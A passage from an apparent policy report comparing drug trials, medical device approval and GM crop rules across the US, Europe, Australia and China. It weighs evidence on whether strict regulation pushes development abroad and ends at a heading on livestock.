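Comparisons of total waiting time are rougher. An Applied Clinical Trials (2026) article on a senior FDA official's views puts Phase I timelines at up to two years in the United States and about nine months in China. Because the American figure is an upper limit, the typical gap may be smaller. Figures in Yicai Global's *China's Clinical Trial Registrations Surpass 5,000 for First Time in 2025* imply that about a quarter of Chinese projects took more than six months to sign up their first volunteer.

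An American company needs an Australian sponsor to take legal responsibility for a trial in Australia, and only a Chinese legal entity can start a study under China's new rules. That entity can be a drug company or a hospital, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025). A foreign company can therefore work through a Chinese subsidiary or partner, or wait and buy the rights to a drug that a Chinese company has already tested in people.

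### Growth in China and displacement to Australia

China overtook the United States in Phase I trials in 2021. Verst (2026) told a US House committee that by 2025 China had 31% of the world's Phase I starts, counted by country, and the United States had 27%. The United States still leads in the larger Phase II and III trials. In the first quarter of 2026, China accounted for a third of new trials across all three phases, according to industry data in *Clinical Trials Day 2026 Q1 study trends* (Kartal Allen, 2026).

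Counts of all Chinese trials vary widely. Yicai Global reports just over 5,000 registrations for 2025, while HHS gives more than 7,100 for 2024. TranspariMED's *New study shows that China is now a global powerhouse* cites a study that combined several registries and found more than 11,000 for 2023, about 50% more than in the United States. The totals differ partly because registries cover different kinds of study, so a comparison between countries is useful only if both counts cover the same kinds.

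China's rise is mostly growth, so it is weak evidence that trials moved there from other countries. *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026), by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug developers, attributes the rise largely to trials that take place only in China and are sponsored by young companies or initiated by doctors. A registry study covering 2014 to 2023, *Registered clinical trial trends evolved differently in East Asia vs the United States*, also found that China's randomised trials were mostly domestic. America's share of trials can fall because of such growth even if no American trial moves abroad, as its share of drug research did in the 1970s.

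Australia is a clearer case of displacement. North American biotechnology companies sponsor 42% of its Phase I cancer trials, according to IFP, and companies repeatedly cite the faster start as a main reason for going there. Some of those trials might never have happened if the companies had had to wait at home.

Cost also attracts companies to Australia. IFP estimates that Phase I trials cost about 28% less there than in the United States, and a company without revenue can claim back 43.5% of eligible research spending. A trial that costs $5 million in the United States would cost $3.6 million in Australia, or about $2 million after the refund if all the spending were eligible. The refund would then save slightly more than the lower prices.

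A six-month head start could be worth more. At $2 million a month, the company would spend $12 million in that time. It would have done some of that work anyway, but if it saved only a quarter of the money, the faster start would be worth as much as the lower prices and the refund combined. Hospital lawyers, slow recruitment and companies' own caution also contribute to the delay, though, and neither IFP's interviews nor the official waiting times isolate the effect of regulation.

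### What the FDA accepts from abroad

A drug that passes its first trial in Melbourne or Shanghai still needs FDA approval before it can be sold in the United States, which Verst calls the most sought-after market for new medicines. The FDA accepts results from a foreign trial that it did not authorise if the trial was well designed, followed international standards for ethics review and consent, and is open to FDA inspection. A company that relies only on foreign results must also show that they apply to American patients and medical practice. In 2022, the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from Innovent and Eli Lilly whose main trial was conducted only in China. The agency recommended another trial, conducted in several countries.

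Testing abroad therefore postpones much of the American paperwork without removing it. To run its next trial in the United States, a company must submit the usual application, including manufacturing data, but by then it knows how the drug behaves in people. As in the 1970s, it can also abandon drugs that fail in trials abroad before paying for an American application.

### The safety of volunteers

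The FDA inspected 1.9% of domestic trial sites and 0.7% of foreign ones in the 2008 fiscal year, according to a 2010 report by the health department's inspector general. These figures are old, and inspection rates are a poor guide to how many volunteers were harmed.

IFP argues that Australian trials are as safe as American ones, because Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of a difference. But it names no study that compared injuries or failures of consent in the two countries, and serious injuries in early trials are rare enough that a real difference could go unnoticed. If one volunteer in 1,000 suffered a serious injury in one country and two in 1,000 in the other, a study would need about 23,500 volunteers in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

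Concerns about China are more specific. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions calls to better protect volunteers there and to change how the FDA inspects Chinese trials. Chinese officials have also acted against hospitals that sold unproven treatments as research. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) describes draft rules to close loopholes that had let some institutions profit from experimental treatment. Under the State Council regulation, nobody may charge volunteers for taking part in a study, and hospitals may charge for a treatment only after the health ministry has approved it for clinical use. Chinese regulators evidently saw a problem, but it is unclear from these measures how many patients it affected or whether injuries were more common than in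 American trials.

### Martin Cline's gene therapy experiments

Companies that test drugs in Australia have permission to do so, but Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), went abroad in 1980 without his university's permission and did not tell his hosts everything. The Grant Appeals Board's *GAB Decision 340* (1982), the ruling on his appeal against the loss of a federal grant, sets out the facts.

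In May 1979, Cline asked a UCLA committee to review a plan for gene transfer in patients with sickle cell disease. A year later, the committee had still not decided. In July 1980, he treated one patient in Israel and one in Italy, both with beta-thalassaemia, another inherited blood disease. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) described him as the first scientist known to have used genetic engineering on humans.

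An Israeli committee had approved the experiment, and the head of an Italian hospital division had agreed to it orally. Both patients gave written consent. But none of Cline's proposals involved recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources), which was subject to special American guidelines. He used it anyway and told the Israeli doctors by telephone after returning home. He later said that it made success more likely and added no risk. UCLA's committee had rejected his original proposal because it wanted more experiments in mice first.

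UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily as head of his division, and he later resigned. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, withheld $162,283 from one of his grants. It also required advance approval for his future work with human subjects or recombinant DNA, and sent its report to the other institutes funding him. The Grant Appeals Board upheld the loss of the grant in August 1982. Cline had complained that UCLA's review was slow and inexpert, but the board rejected this justification.

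The American rules applied to Cline abroad because UCLA employed him and the NIH had funded the early stages of the work. A researcher with private money and no university post would have risked much less.

### The American response

American officials have responded to the competition mainly by trying to speed up trials at home. In June 2026, HHS announced a set of reforms called Operation TrialBlazer. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), another law firm's briefing, links the reforms to companies' preference for Australia and China. HHS wants the FDA to state more clearly what a Phase I application must contain. The FDA is also considering a rule that would let one ethics board review a trial for all participating hospitals.

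The main reform borrows from Australia. Under a pilot programme, research hospitals and other outside institutions will help companies prepare their applications, and the FDA will review each part as it is finished. Ethics review can run at the same time. Because the FDA will still decide whether a trial may start, IFP warns that the outside review could add delay. The FDA formally announced the programme in September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). There are no results yet, because the agency planned to choose the outside reviewers by the end of the year and receive the first trial applications in 2027 (BioCentury, 2026, *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot*).

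Other proposals would make foreign testing less attractive. Arnold & Porter reports that talks on the next drug user-fee law have included discounts for domestic development and possibly higher fees for applications without American trial data. The higher fee would apply mainly to drugs tested entirely abroad, including those tested only in China. A company that ran its first trial in Australia and later trials in the United States would probably avoid it, because its application would contain American data.

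Many of these reforms reduce only paperwork and waiting, but some reduce the evidence required before the first dose. In some cases, HHS would accept safety tests in one animal species instead of two, or laboratory and computer methods in place of animal tests. BioCentury's *FDA proposing pathway to cut time to first-in-human trials* (2026) contrasts this with countries that have mostly set tighter deadlines for reviews. The change would not weaken protection for volunteers if the new methods predict harm as well as animal tests do. That is plausible for well-understood types of drug but harder to establish for new ones.

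The standard for selling a drug has changed less, although HHS's plan includes draft guidance on approving many drugs based on one rigorous trial plus supporting evidence, instead of the two trials the FDA has traditionally expected. Congress has allowed approval based on one trial since 1997, and HHS cites better science as the reason to use it more widely, so foreign competition may have had little to do with the change.

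China has been tightening its rules for hospital-run trials while the United States loosens its own. BioCentury's *New rules add rigor while fueling China's gene and cell therapy engine* (2026) describes the new regulation as stricter but still fast. A hospital that tests a new treatment without approval from its academic and ethics committees now faces a three-year ban on such research and a fine of at least 500,000 yuan.

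## Medical devices in Europe and the United States

In the 2000s, many American makers of medical devices went to Europe to make their first sales, whereas drug companies go to Australia or China to run a quick first trial. European regulators required less proof that high-risk devices worked, so European patients often received new implants years before Americans did. The European Union (EU) adopted stricter rules in 2017, and many manufacturers say they now launch in the United States first.

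### Two standards of proof

Europe and the United States both sort medical devices by risk, from bandages up to life-sustaining implants, which belong to Class III. Grennan and Town explain in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020) that the rules differed most for Class III.

Congress put the FDA in charge of devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured several thousand women. Before selling a high-risk (Class III) device, a company generally has to show through randomised trials that the device is safe and effective. These trials can involve thousands of patients and cost tens of millions of dollars. For many lower-risk devices, the company can take a quicker route, known as 510(k), by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study are usually enough.

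In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies, rather than a government agency, approved devices. Under a 1993 directive, the manufacturer chose one of more than 70 of these bodies, which the member states designate and audit. If the notified body was satisfied, the device received a CE mark and could be sold in every member state. The device had to perform "as intended" and be likely to be safe, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA are at higher risk*, and only some high-risk devices needed clinical testing. Grennan and Town compare the European requirements for Class III devices to the first two phases of drug trials, and the additional US requirements to the large third phase.

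European governments had just been through a long and frustrating effort to harmonise their food and drug rules, and wanted a less bureaucratic system for other products. They used the same approach for devices as for toys and pressure vessels. The difference between European and American rules therefore had little to do with the state of the device industry, which makes this comparison more reliable than many of those on pollution rules.

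### Europe as the first market

PlasticsToday's *Gone Are the Days of Europe-First Medical Device Innovation* (2022) describes launching in Europe first as the accepted strategy for decades, because a CE mark was faster, cheaper and more predictable than approval elsewhere. As with the drug lag, only the first sale moved; companies did not have to move their laboratories or factories.

The best count comes from Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*. They identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. The United States also approved 206 of them, and 129 of those (63%) had reached Europe first.

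The delay depended on the American regulatory route. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* gives the median gap as one month for devices that took the 510(k) route and 36.3 months for those that needed a new Class III approval. The gap almost disappeared where the FDA asked for little clinical evidence, which suggests that the proof rule caused most of the delay. If companies had preferred Europe for its prices or hospitals, they would probably have launched both kinds of device there well ahead of the United States.

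Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined 27 high-risk heart and circulation devices newly approved in Europe. Only 7 also had FDA approval, which came three to seven years later. Orthopaedic devices were an exception. According to OrthoBuzz (2016), an orthopaedic surgeons' blog, data from Hwang and colleagues show that the FDA approved these devices faster than Europe did.

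### Alerts and recalls

Hwang and colleagues then searched regulators' databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016, at least five years after each device's European approval. They found alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices that Europe had approved first (27%) and 11 of the 77 that the United States had approved first (14%). The Europe-first group included 103 devices that the United States had not approved.

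Raw percentages can mislead if, for example, one group contains more heart implants or has been on sale for longer. Hwang and colleagues therefore estimated a hazard ratio, adjusted for time, area of medicine, regulatory route and company size. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which devices in two groups get their first alert, counting at each point after approval only the devices that have had none so far. The rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe, and 4.6 times as high for recalls alone. This does not mean that 2.9 times as many devices eventually had a problem, and the raw difference was about twofold.

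The 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest difference to a very large one. The interval is wide partly because only 11 devices in the American group had any problem.

Europe's lighter review may not have caused the extra alerts. A commentary in the trade magazine 24x7 questioned why a device that the FDA eventually cleared should be worse for having reached Europe first. Companies may have sold an earlier version in Europe and corrected its faults before the American launch. Riskier devices may also have gone to Europe first, because a company with a complicated new implant or weak evidence had the most to gain from avoiding a large American trial. Such devices might have caused more trouble wherever they were first sold, and adjusting for company size and regulatory route would only partly remove that difference.

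Stricter European rules could have prevented some of the alerts if lighter review let through faults that a trial would have caught. But if companies were choosing Europe for their riskier devices, the American rule was shifting danger onto European patients, much as critics of strict rules say. Both may have happened, and these data can't separate the two effects. In either case, Europeans were the first to use many devices whose faults were still unknown.

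Alerts and recalls are also only a rough measure of harm, since they do not show how many patients a device injured. European records were especially poor. The systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* describes a study in which researchers asked the manufacturers of 192 recalled devices in Britain for details such as the clinical evidence behind the approval. Four manufacturers supplied them. If regulators missed problems with devices sold only in Europe, the true gap could be larger than the one Hwang and colleagues found.

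Industry and the FDA had already disagreed about this. Grennan and Town cite reports by the consulting firm BCG that found no difference in recalls among devices sold in both Europe and the United States. The FDA replied with a study of 12 devices that Europe had approved but the FDA had not. Four had caused significant harm to patients, and the other eight would not have met the FDA's standard for effectiveness. These cases show that FDA review sometimes kept out bad devices, but not how often. BCG's comparison excludes devices that the United States never approved, where most of the benefit of a stricter rule should appear.

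### How long should a stent trial last?

Recalls capture only the worst failures. Doctors may need a large trial to learn that a device is mediocre. Grennan and Town studied this problem for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries.

The data cover monthly stent prices and quantities at 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in five European countries between 2004 and 2013. European doctors had 39 stents to choose from on average, and American doctors had 11. About 81% of the stents sold in Europe never reached the United States, though they made up only 23% of the stents used there. The rest arrived an average of 10 months later than in Europe, or 17 months later for the more advanced stents that release a drug.

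Europeans had more stents to choose from but less information about them. Grennan and Town found published trials completed before launch for 86% of the stents sold in the United States and 20% of those sold in Europe. Where such trials existed, the median number of patients was 1,313 before launch in the United States and 280 before launch in Europe.

The study relies on the fact that some stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers were running the larger trials that the FDA required. Over time, European hospitals used these stents more, and their use fluctuated less from month to month. Both changes would be expected if doctors were learning from the trials and preferred devices they knew more about. Stents without an American trial showed neither change. European doctors apparently learned almost nothing from everyday use, probably because nobody systematically linked the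 stents to patients' later outcomes.

Companies put their better stents into American trials, which could have biased the comparison. But doctors were at first about as uncertain about those stents as about the others, so there was as much to learn about the stents that companies left out of the trials.

Grennan and Town then built a model of the choice between more evidence and earlier access. They measure doctors' uncertainty about a new stent's quality by a standard deviation, σ. Each source of information adds to the precision of what doctors know, which is 1/σ². With their estimates, rounded, the formula is:

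1/σ² = 10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × T

The first number reflects what doctors can assume about any new stent, and the second measures the information from European testing. T is the number of months of American-style trial beyond the European requirement. European testing therefore provided as much information as nearly 12 months of an American trial.

Doctors make fewer bad choices when they are less uncertain about how good each stent is. They tend to pick the stents they overrate, so the chosen stent is, on average, worse than they expected. The model measures this gap in dollars.

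| Extra months of trial | Uncertainty (σ) | Average disappointment per procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | $560 |
| 6 | 0.16 | $429 |
| 12 | 0.14 | $348 |
| 18 | 0.13 | $292 |
| 24 | 0.12 | $252 |
| 30 | 0.11 | $221 |

The first six months of evidence reduce the loss by $131, and the last six reduce it by only $31. Every extra month also delays patients' access to new stents and costs the manufacturer about $1.6 million, which may persuade some companies not to launch. The best time to stop is when another month of evidence is no longer worth the delay and expense.

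The best premarket requirement for stents would have been 16 to 17 months longer than Europe's, give or take a few months. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from this best policy. Adopting the best policy in Europe would have raised the total value of the European stent market, to patients and companies together, by about 4% to 6%.

However, Europe was already getting much of this information from American trials. Grennan and Town estimate that if the United States had lowered its requirements to the European level, Europe would have lost 6.4% of the value it got from stents. Once they allowed for what Europeans learned from American trials, the best extra trial length for Europe fell to between 6 and 13 months. The gain from the extra trials fell to between 1% and 3%, and the lower figure was not clearly different from zero. A country with lax rules can therefore do fairly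 well as long as regulators in a large market elsewhere require trials.

The estimate applies to a product that already had good alternatives. If no stents had been on sale in 2004, earlier access would have been worth more, and the best extra trial would have lasted only 7 or 8 months. With half as much uncertainty about new stents, it would have lasted 5 months or less. Both regions screened stents for basic safety, so the study cannot show what would happen without that screening.

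A more serious problem is that the model omits research that never began. It accounts for companies that decide not to launch a finished stent, but not for those that stop inventing because trials are expensive. Peltzman, who reached the opposite conclusion about American drug rules, did count products that never appeared. Grennan and Town's result is strong evidence that large stent trials were worthwhile, but weaker evidence about the whole device industry.

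Better monitoring after sale could reduce the need to choose between speed and evidence. In the model, if doctors could learn as much from everyday use as from a trial, at no extra cost, the best policy would be to require no additional trial before sale, and total value would rise by up to 18%. Grennan and Town do not know how close real monitoring could come to this. Everyday use lacks a trial's random assignment, but it covers more patients and can reveal rare problems.

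### Europe tightens its rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 took effect in 2021. It requires more data on high-risk devices, both before and after they go on sale. A companion regulation covers diagnostic tests. Together they made the EU, which had attracted first launches, harder to enter, so researchers can test whether development moves in the opposite direction, away from Europe.

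Under the new standard, notified bodies had to recertify old devices as well as certify new ones, which created a long queue. Citeline's *Extensive EU Medtech Regulatory Survey Reveals Scale Of MDR Hurdles* reports a survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, which found that only 69,239 of more than 500,000 devices with certificates under the old rules had obtained new ones after three years. The EU extended the transition periods several times because notified bodies lacked capacity, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. A company that avoided Europe in these years may have been put off by the evidence required, the wait, or both.

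Several surveys suggest that first launches did shift to the United States:

| Survey | Who answered | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| BCG and UCLA Biodesign, 2022 | 104 senior executives | The United States had become the preferred market for a global launch |
| MedTech Europe, 2024 | 138 device makers | Choice of the EU for first launch down 33% among large firms and 19% among small and medium-sized ones |
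| Manufacturer survey, 2025 | Device and diagnostics makers | About four in ten no longer launched new products in the EU, and more than half of those started in the United States |

The details come from MedTech Dive, Medical Device Network and a summary by the consultancy The FDA Group, *New MDR/IVDR Survey Finds Europe's MedTech Innovation Engine is Slowing*. MedTech Europe (2025) also says that many firms have less money to invest in research, probably because they are spending it on compliance.

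These figures may not be reliable. MedTech Europe represents the companies that have to pay for compliance, and it has been campaigning for relief. Firms with complaints are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire, and executives' accounts of company strategy may not match where devices went on sale. Nobody appears to have repeated the count by Hwang and colleagues for devices approved after 2021. Some shift probably took place, because the surveys all show the same direction of change and it fits the earlier pattern, but the size of the shift is much less certain.

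The FDA had also become more attractive. In BCG's *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU*, 79% of respondents agreed that the agency was responding effectively to advances in medical technology. Some 64% of American respondents said the FDA was adapting well to digital technology, while 34% of Europeans said the same of their own authorities. Some companies might therefore have changed their plans even if Europe had kept its rules the same.

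A company that moves to the United States with a new Class III implant still faces strict rules, because it has to satisfy the FDA, usually with a large trial. American patients may now be the first to use the implant, but there is more evidence about it than Europeans had about new implants in the 2000s. The move is more worrying for devices that can use the 510(k) route, where the FDA may require less clinical evidence than European regulators now do.

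Some development seems to have stopped rather than moved to another country. In the survey that The FDA Group summarises, 53% of manufacturers said they had cut research and development over the previous five years because of the new rules, and nearly half of those had cut it by more than 75%. The same caution applies to these answers, and they are not a measure of how many useful devices patients lost. Respondents to a separate study commissioned by the EU were also pessimistic. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, 34% thought the regulations would not support innovation over the next five to ten years, and 11% thought they would support it significantly.

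### The proposed relief

Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports in *Medical devices*, a European Parliament briefing, that the EU's own evaluation found the rules had caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules. It estimated that this would save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025).

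Part of the proposal addresses the queue for assessment. It would set time limits for notified bodies' assessments, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, adds that it would end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates and create special routes for breakthrough devices. Other parts would relax the checks. Some devices would move to a less demanding risk class, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) reports that the changes would streamline clinical evidence requirements and reduce the role of notified bodies.

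The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. The European Parliament's public health committee had approved a version that largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The relief companies had received by then was mostly extra time to comply.

Faster assessments and fewer renewals could bring devices to patients sooner without reducing what doctors know about them. Weaker clinical evidence would be harder to justify for implants like stents. In an article for the London School of Economics, Grennan and Town called Europe's tougher clinical requirements "a step in the right direction" for stents, but warned against carelessly applying that result to other products.

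## Genetically modified crops and livestock

While new implants were reaching European patients early, European governments were making genetically modified crops very hard to grow. Scientists change the DNA of these crops in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species so that the plant resists insects or survives a weedkiller. Farmers in 26 countries planted 191.7 million hectares of them in 2018 (Ichim, 2020, *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*). The EU had 0.06% of that area, all of it in Spain and Portugal.

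Companies and universities also test far fewer modified plants in European fields than they did in the 1990s. Some of this work moved abroad, but most of the decline came before the strict laws and rulings that critics usually blame for driving the work away.

### Approval by evidence and by vote

In the EU, a company must apply separately for each genetic modification, and permission to import a crop for food or feed does not include permission to grow it. The European Food Safety Authority reviews the company's safety data, then the European Commission drafts a decision and the member states vote on it. Approval needs 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population (Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*). If the vote is deadlocked, an appeal committee votes, and if that vote also fails, the decision returns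 to the Commission.

A company can therefore satisfy the scientists and still wait indefinitely for a decision. The only modified crop that EU farmers grow is MON810, a maize that makes its own insecticide. The EU approved it in 1998. *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* (Hundleby and Harwood, 2018) reports that the application to renew its cultivation permit had been pending since 2007. In a 2017 vote, 14 states opposed renewal, 8 supported it and 6 abstained. Farmers can keep planting MON810 because the old permit stays valid until the EU decides.

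The chemical company BASF waited 13 years for permission to grow a potato with altered starch for industrial use. It got permission in 2010 and soon withdrew the potato, citing a lack of market acceptance. A court later annulled the approval because the European Commission had not followed the correct procedure.

For cultivation, the European system has worked more like a ban than a premarket proof rule. A drug company that sends the FDA good evidence can expect to sell its drug, but seed companies in Europe have had no such assurance. Their behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how developers respond when good evidence brings approval.

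The EU has approved genetically modified crops for import far more often than for cultivation. By 2018, it had granted 99 approvals for food and 100 for animal feed, but only 3 for cultivation. Import approval is still slow. *European Court of Justice delivers no justice to Europe on genome-edited crops* (Schulman, Oksman-Caldentey and Teeri, 2019) cites an industry estimate that it takes six years and costs €11–17 million for each crop.

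The EU approved no new modified crops between about 1999 and 2003, after a series of food scandals and while environmental groups were campaigning hard against the crops. During this moratorium, which the World Trade Organization later found illegal, the EU replaced its 1990 directive on modified organisms with the stricter Directive 2001/18. Since 2015, any member state has been able to ban cultivation on its own territory without giving a scientific reason, and 19 have done so.

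### The fall in field trials

Anyone who wants to test a modified plant outdoors in the EU must first notify the national authority, which decides whether to allow the trial. Ichim counted these notifications up to 2018. *The history of GM crops in Italy* (Defez, Errigo and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of 940 from October 2002 to October 2024. Subtracting Ichim's count leaves about 72 after 2018.

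| Period | Notifications | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2001 | 1,687 | about 170 |
| 2002–2018 | 868 | about 50 |
| of which 2014–2018 | about 50 | about 10 |
| 2019 to October 2024 | about 72 | about 12 |

The last row is approximate, because the two studies may have treated withdrawn applications differently.

Notifications fell by 76% during the moratorium, before Directive 2001/18 applied, so the directive cannot have caused the drop. The moratorium is a more likely cause. It did not forbid trials, but a company has little reason to test a crop it cannot expect to sell, so blocking market access can reduce research at home.

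A second decline began in 2010, eight years after the directive took effect. By 2014 there were only about ten notifications a year, so the number could not drop much further when the EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the directive covers gene-edited plants. The annual number has not fallen since then.

The number of trials also varies widely among countries that apply the same directive. Spain accounts for 422 of the 940 notifications since 2002, Italy for 10 and Austria for none. The directive alone therefore probably does not explain why some countries have few or no trials.

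Italy ran about 300 trials of modified crops between 1992 and 2004. A 2005 law then required anyone planting a modified crop to follow an official protocol for that species. Italy never formally banned trials, but 19 years later the agriculture ministry had not approved any protocols, and without one nobody could start a trial, even for basic research. One project at the University of Tuscia, with modified cherry, olive and kiwi trees, continued through automatic renewals of an old permit. In 2012, its leader had to destroy the trees just as they were beginning to produce results.

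### Vandals, shoppers and small markets

France does not ban trials by law either, but it has had none since 2013, and nobody has applied to run one. Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*, report that French researchers and companies moved trials to places such as Britain and Argentina. They do not say how many trials moved, so we don't know what share of the trials France would otherwise have hosted went abroad.

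Opponents of the crops destroyed trials in several countries, which made running trials there risky. Activists also attacked commercial fields in France, where farmers had expanded their MON810 maize from about 500 hectares in 2005 to 21,200 in 2007. In the Netherlands, according to Defez and colleagues, fear of protests was enough to block trials, although the government generally favoured the technology. A company that moves its trials from France to Argentina may therefore be avoiding vandalism as much as regulation.

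European consumers also disliked the products. In the Commission's opinion surveys, support for developing modified food fell from 50% in 1996 to 26% in 2010. Concern about modified ingredients seems to have eased later, falling from 66% of people in 2010 to 27% in 2019, though the surveys offered different lists of risks. Trials did not recover as concern fell. Either public opinion was not the main obstacle by then, or companies had stopped expecting it to matter.

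The European market for the available crops was also small. MON810 helps only where certain caterpillars damage maize, which is one reason its use in Europe is concentrated in Spain. A Dutch advisory commission said in 2008 that the crops then available were not very attractive for Dutch farming.

These causes reinforced one another. Public hostility encouraged governments to vote against approvals, and the lack of approvals made companies less willing to pay for trials. The regulations probably reduced research in Europe, but the hostility would have reduced it somewhat even under looser rules.

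### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

Older genetic modification usually adds a gene from another species. Gene editing can instead make a small change at a chosen place in the plant's own DNA, sometimes one that could also arise by natural mutation. Directive 2001/18 exempts plants that breeders mutate with radiation or chemicals, because these methods have a long safety record. Nobody had settled whether the exemption covered gene editing, but Swedish and German authorities had each treated some edited plants as exempt.

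In July 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that the exemption from EU rules on genetically modified organisms for older mutagenesis methods did not cover newer ones, such as gene editing. The court reasoned that the newer methods lacked a long safety record and might carry risks similar to those of adding foreign genes, so the precautionary principle applied.

In one experiment, chemical treatment of wheat caused 104,779 scattered changes in its DNA. A breeder can sell such a plant without a safety review, but an edited plant with one deliberate change needs full authorisation. Schulman and colleagues compare this to allowing fishing with dynamite while banning hooks. They also point out that inspectors often cannot tell an edited plant from an ordinary mutant, which makes the rule hard to enforce on imports.

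The criticism is strong as a comparison of two plants, but the court was interpreting an exemption that lawmakers had tied to a method's history, and gene editing had hardly any history in farming in 2018. The ruling is useful for research on displacement because it tightened the rules on a known date, while Argentina, Brazil, Japan and the United States were exempting many edited plants.

### What seed companies said they did

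Euroseeds, the European seed industry's association, surveyed 62 plant-breeding companies in early 2020. About half were small, with a turnover of up to €50 million, and 10% were large, with more than €450 million. Jorasch (2020), in *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques*, gives the results:

| Reported change after the ruling | Small and medium-sized firms | Large firms |
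|---|---|---|
| Stopped or reduced gene-editing research | about 40% | 33% |
| Shifted product development to markets outside the EU | about 20% | 100% |

Ten per cent of 62 companies is about six, so "all large firms" refers to about six companies and the 33% to two. Companies could choose more than one answer, so the same firm may have cut one project and redirected another.

The smaller firms were more likely to cut research than to redirect it, which would make sense if they had few customers outside Europe. Large and small American drug companies differed in a similar way after 1962. But about half of the smaller seed companies kept at least some of their gene-editing research at the same level. Much of that research uses editing to learn what a gene does, not to produce a plant for sale, so the ruling hardly affected it.

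The second row of the table shows the market a product is meant for, not where the scientists work. A laboratory in Belgium, for example, can develop a maize variety for Brazil. In the survey, the larger companies did gene-editing research both inside and outside the EU, but the published results do not show how many jobs or projects moved between countries.

Jorasch managed advocacy on plant-breeding innovation for Euroseeds, which ran the survey to supply data to a Commission consultation on changing the rules. The companies knew that reports of lost research would help their case. Still, more than 90% of Euroseeds' own members involved in research and breeding replied, and a firm would plausibly drop a product it could no longer expect to sell in its main market. The direction of the effect is more believable than the exact percentages.

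Smyth, McHughen and colleagues (2021), in *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security*, write that immediately after the ruling, BASF and Bayer announced they were moving their gene-editing research out of the EU. According to Ricroch and colleagues, however, the big German firms had moved their research centres abroad before German field trials ended in 2017, because the European market had rejected modified crops. The ruling can therefore only have affected the research that remained.

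### The claim about Europe's share of research

Critics of European policy often cite a fall in Europe's share of the world's agricultural research investment. Smyth and colleagues write that this share fell from a third in the mid-1990s to less than 10% by 2013, and that regulation drove billions of euros elsewhere. Lubieniechi and colleagues repeat the claim but put the later share at less than 8%.

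Both trace the numbers to a consultancy report, Phillips McDougall's *R&D trends for chemical crop protection products* (2013), which the European pesticide industry's association commissioned. The report does show a fall from 33.3% to 7.7%, but those figures are estimates of the share of the world's crop-protection research that went into products meant for the European market, wherever the research took place. Crop protection here means pesticides and crops modified to resist pests or weedkillers, which is only part of agricultural research.

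The consultants calculated the share of new pesticides aimed mainly at Europe and assumed that the same share of pesticide research spending went to Europe. They then divided that amount by total spending on crop-protection research, including research on modified crops.

| | 1980s | 1990s | 2005–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pesticides worldwide | 123 | 128 | 73 |
| Aimed mainly at Europe | 41 (33.3%) | 40 (31.3%) | 12 (16.4%) |
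| Pesticide research spending in a sample year | $1,271m | $2,450m | $3,163m |
| Amount assigned to Europe | $424m | $766m | $520m |
| All crop-protection research | $1,271m | $3,060m | $6,711m |
| Europe's share | 33.3% | 25.0% | 7.7% |

The consultants assigned Europe a larger sum in the last period than in the first, before adjusting for inflation. Europe's share fell partly because companies were spending far more on modified crops, and the consultants assigned none of that spending to Europe. If they had counted only pesticides, Europe's share would have been 16.4% instead of 7.7%.

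The method also treats every new pesticide as equally expensive and attributes none of the products sold worldwide to Europe. For example, the consultants classed the fungicide azoxystrobin as global, although they also listed it among the main products for cereals in Poland and the Czech Republic. They estimated spending in the 1980s by assuming that companies had spent the same share of sales on research as in 1995.

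Retellings also changed the date. The one-third figure is for the 1980s, and by the mid-1990s it had already fallen to a quarter. The consultants attributed the decline to Europe's mature, slow-growing market, the lack of acceptance of modified crops, and harsh regulation, by which they meant mainly pesticide law. The report is reasonable evidence that companies were designing fewer new pesticides for Europe. It does not show that two-thirds or more of Europe's agricultural research moved abroad.

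### Cattle, pigs and salmon

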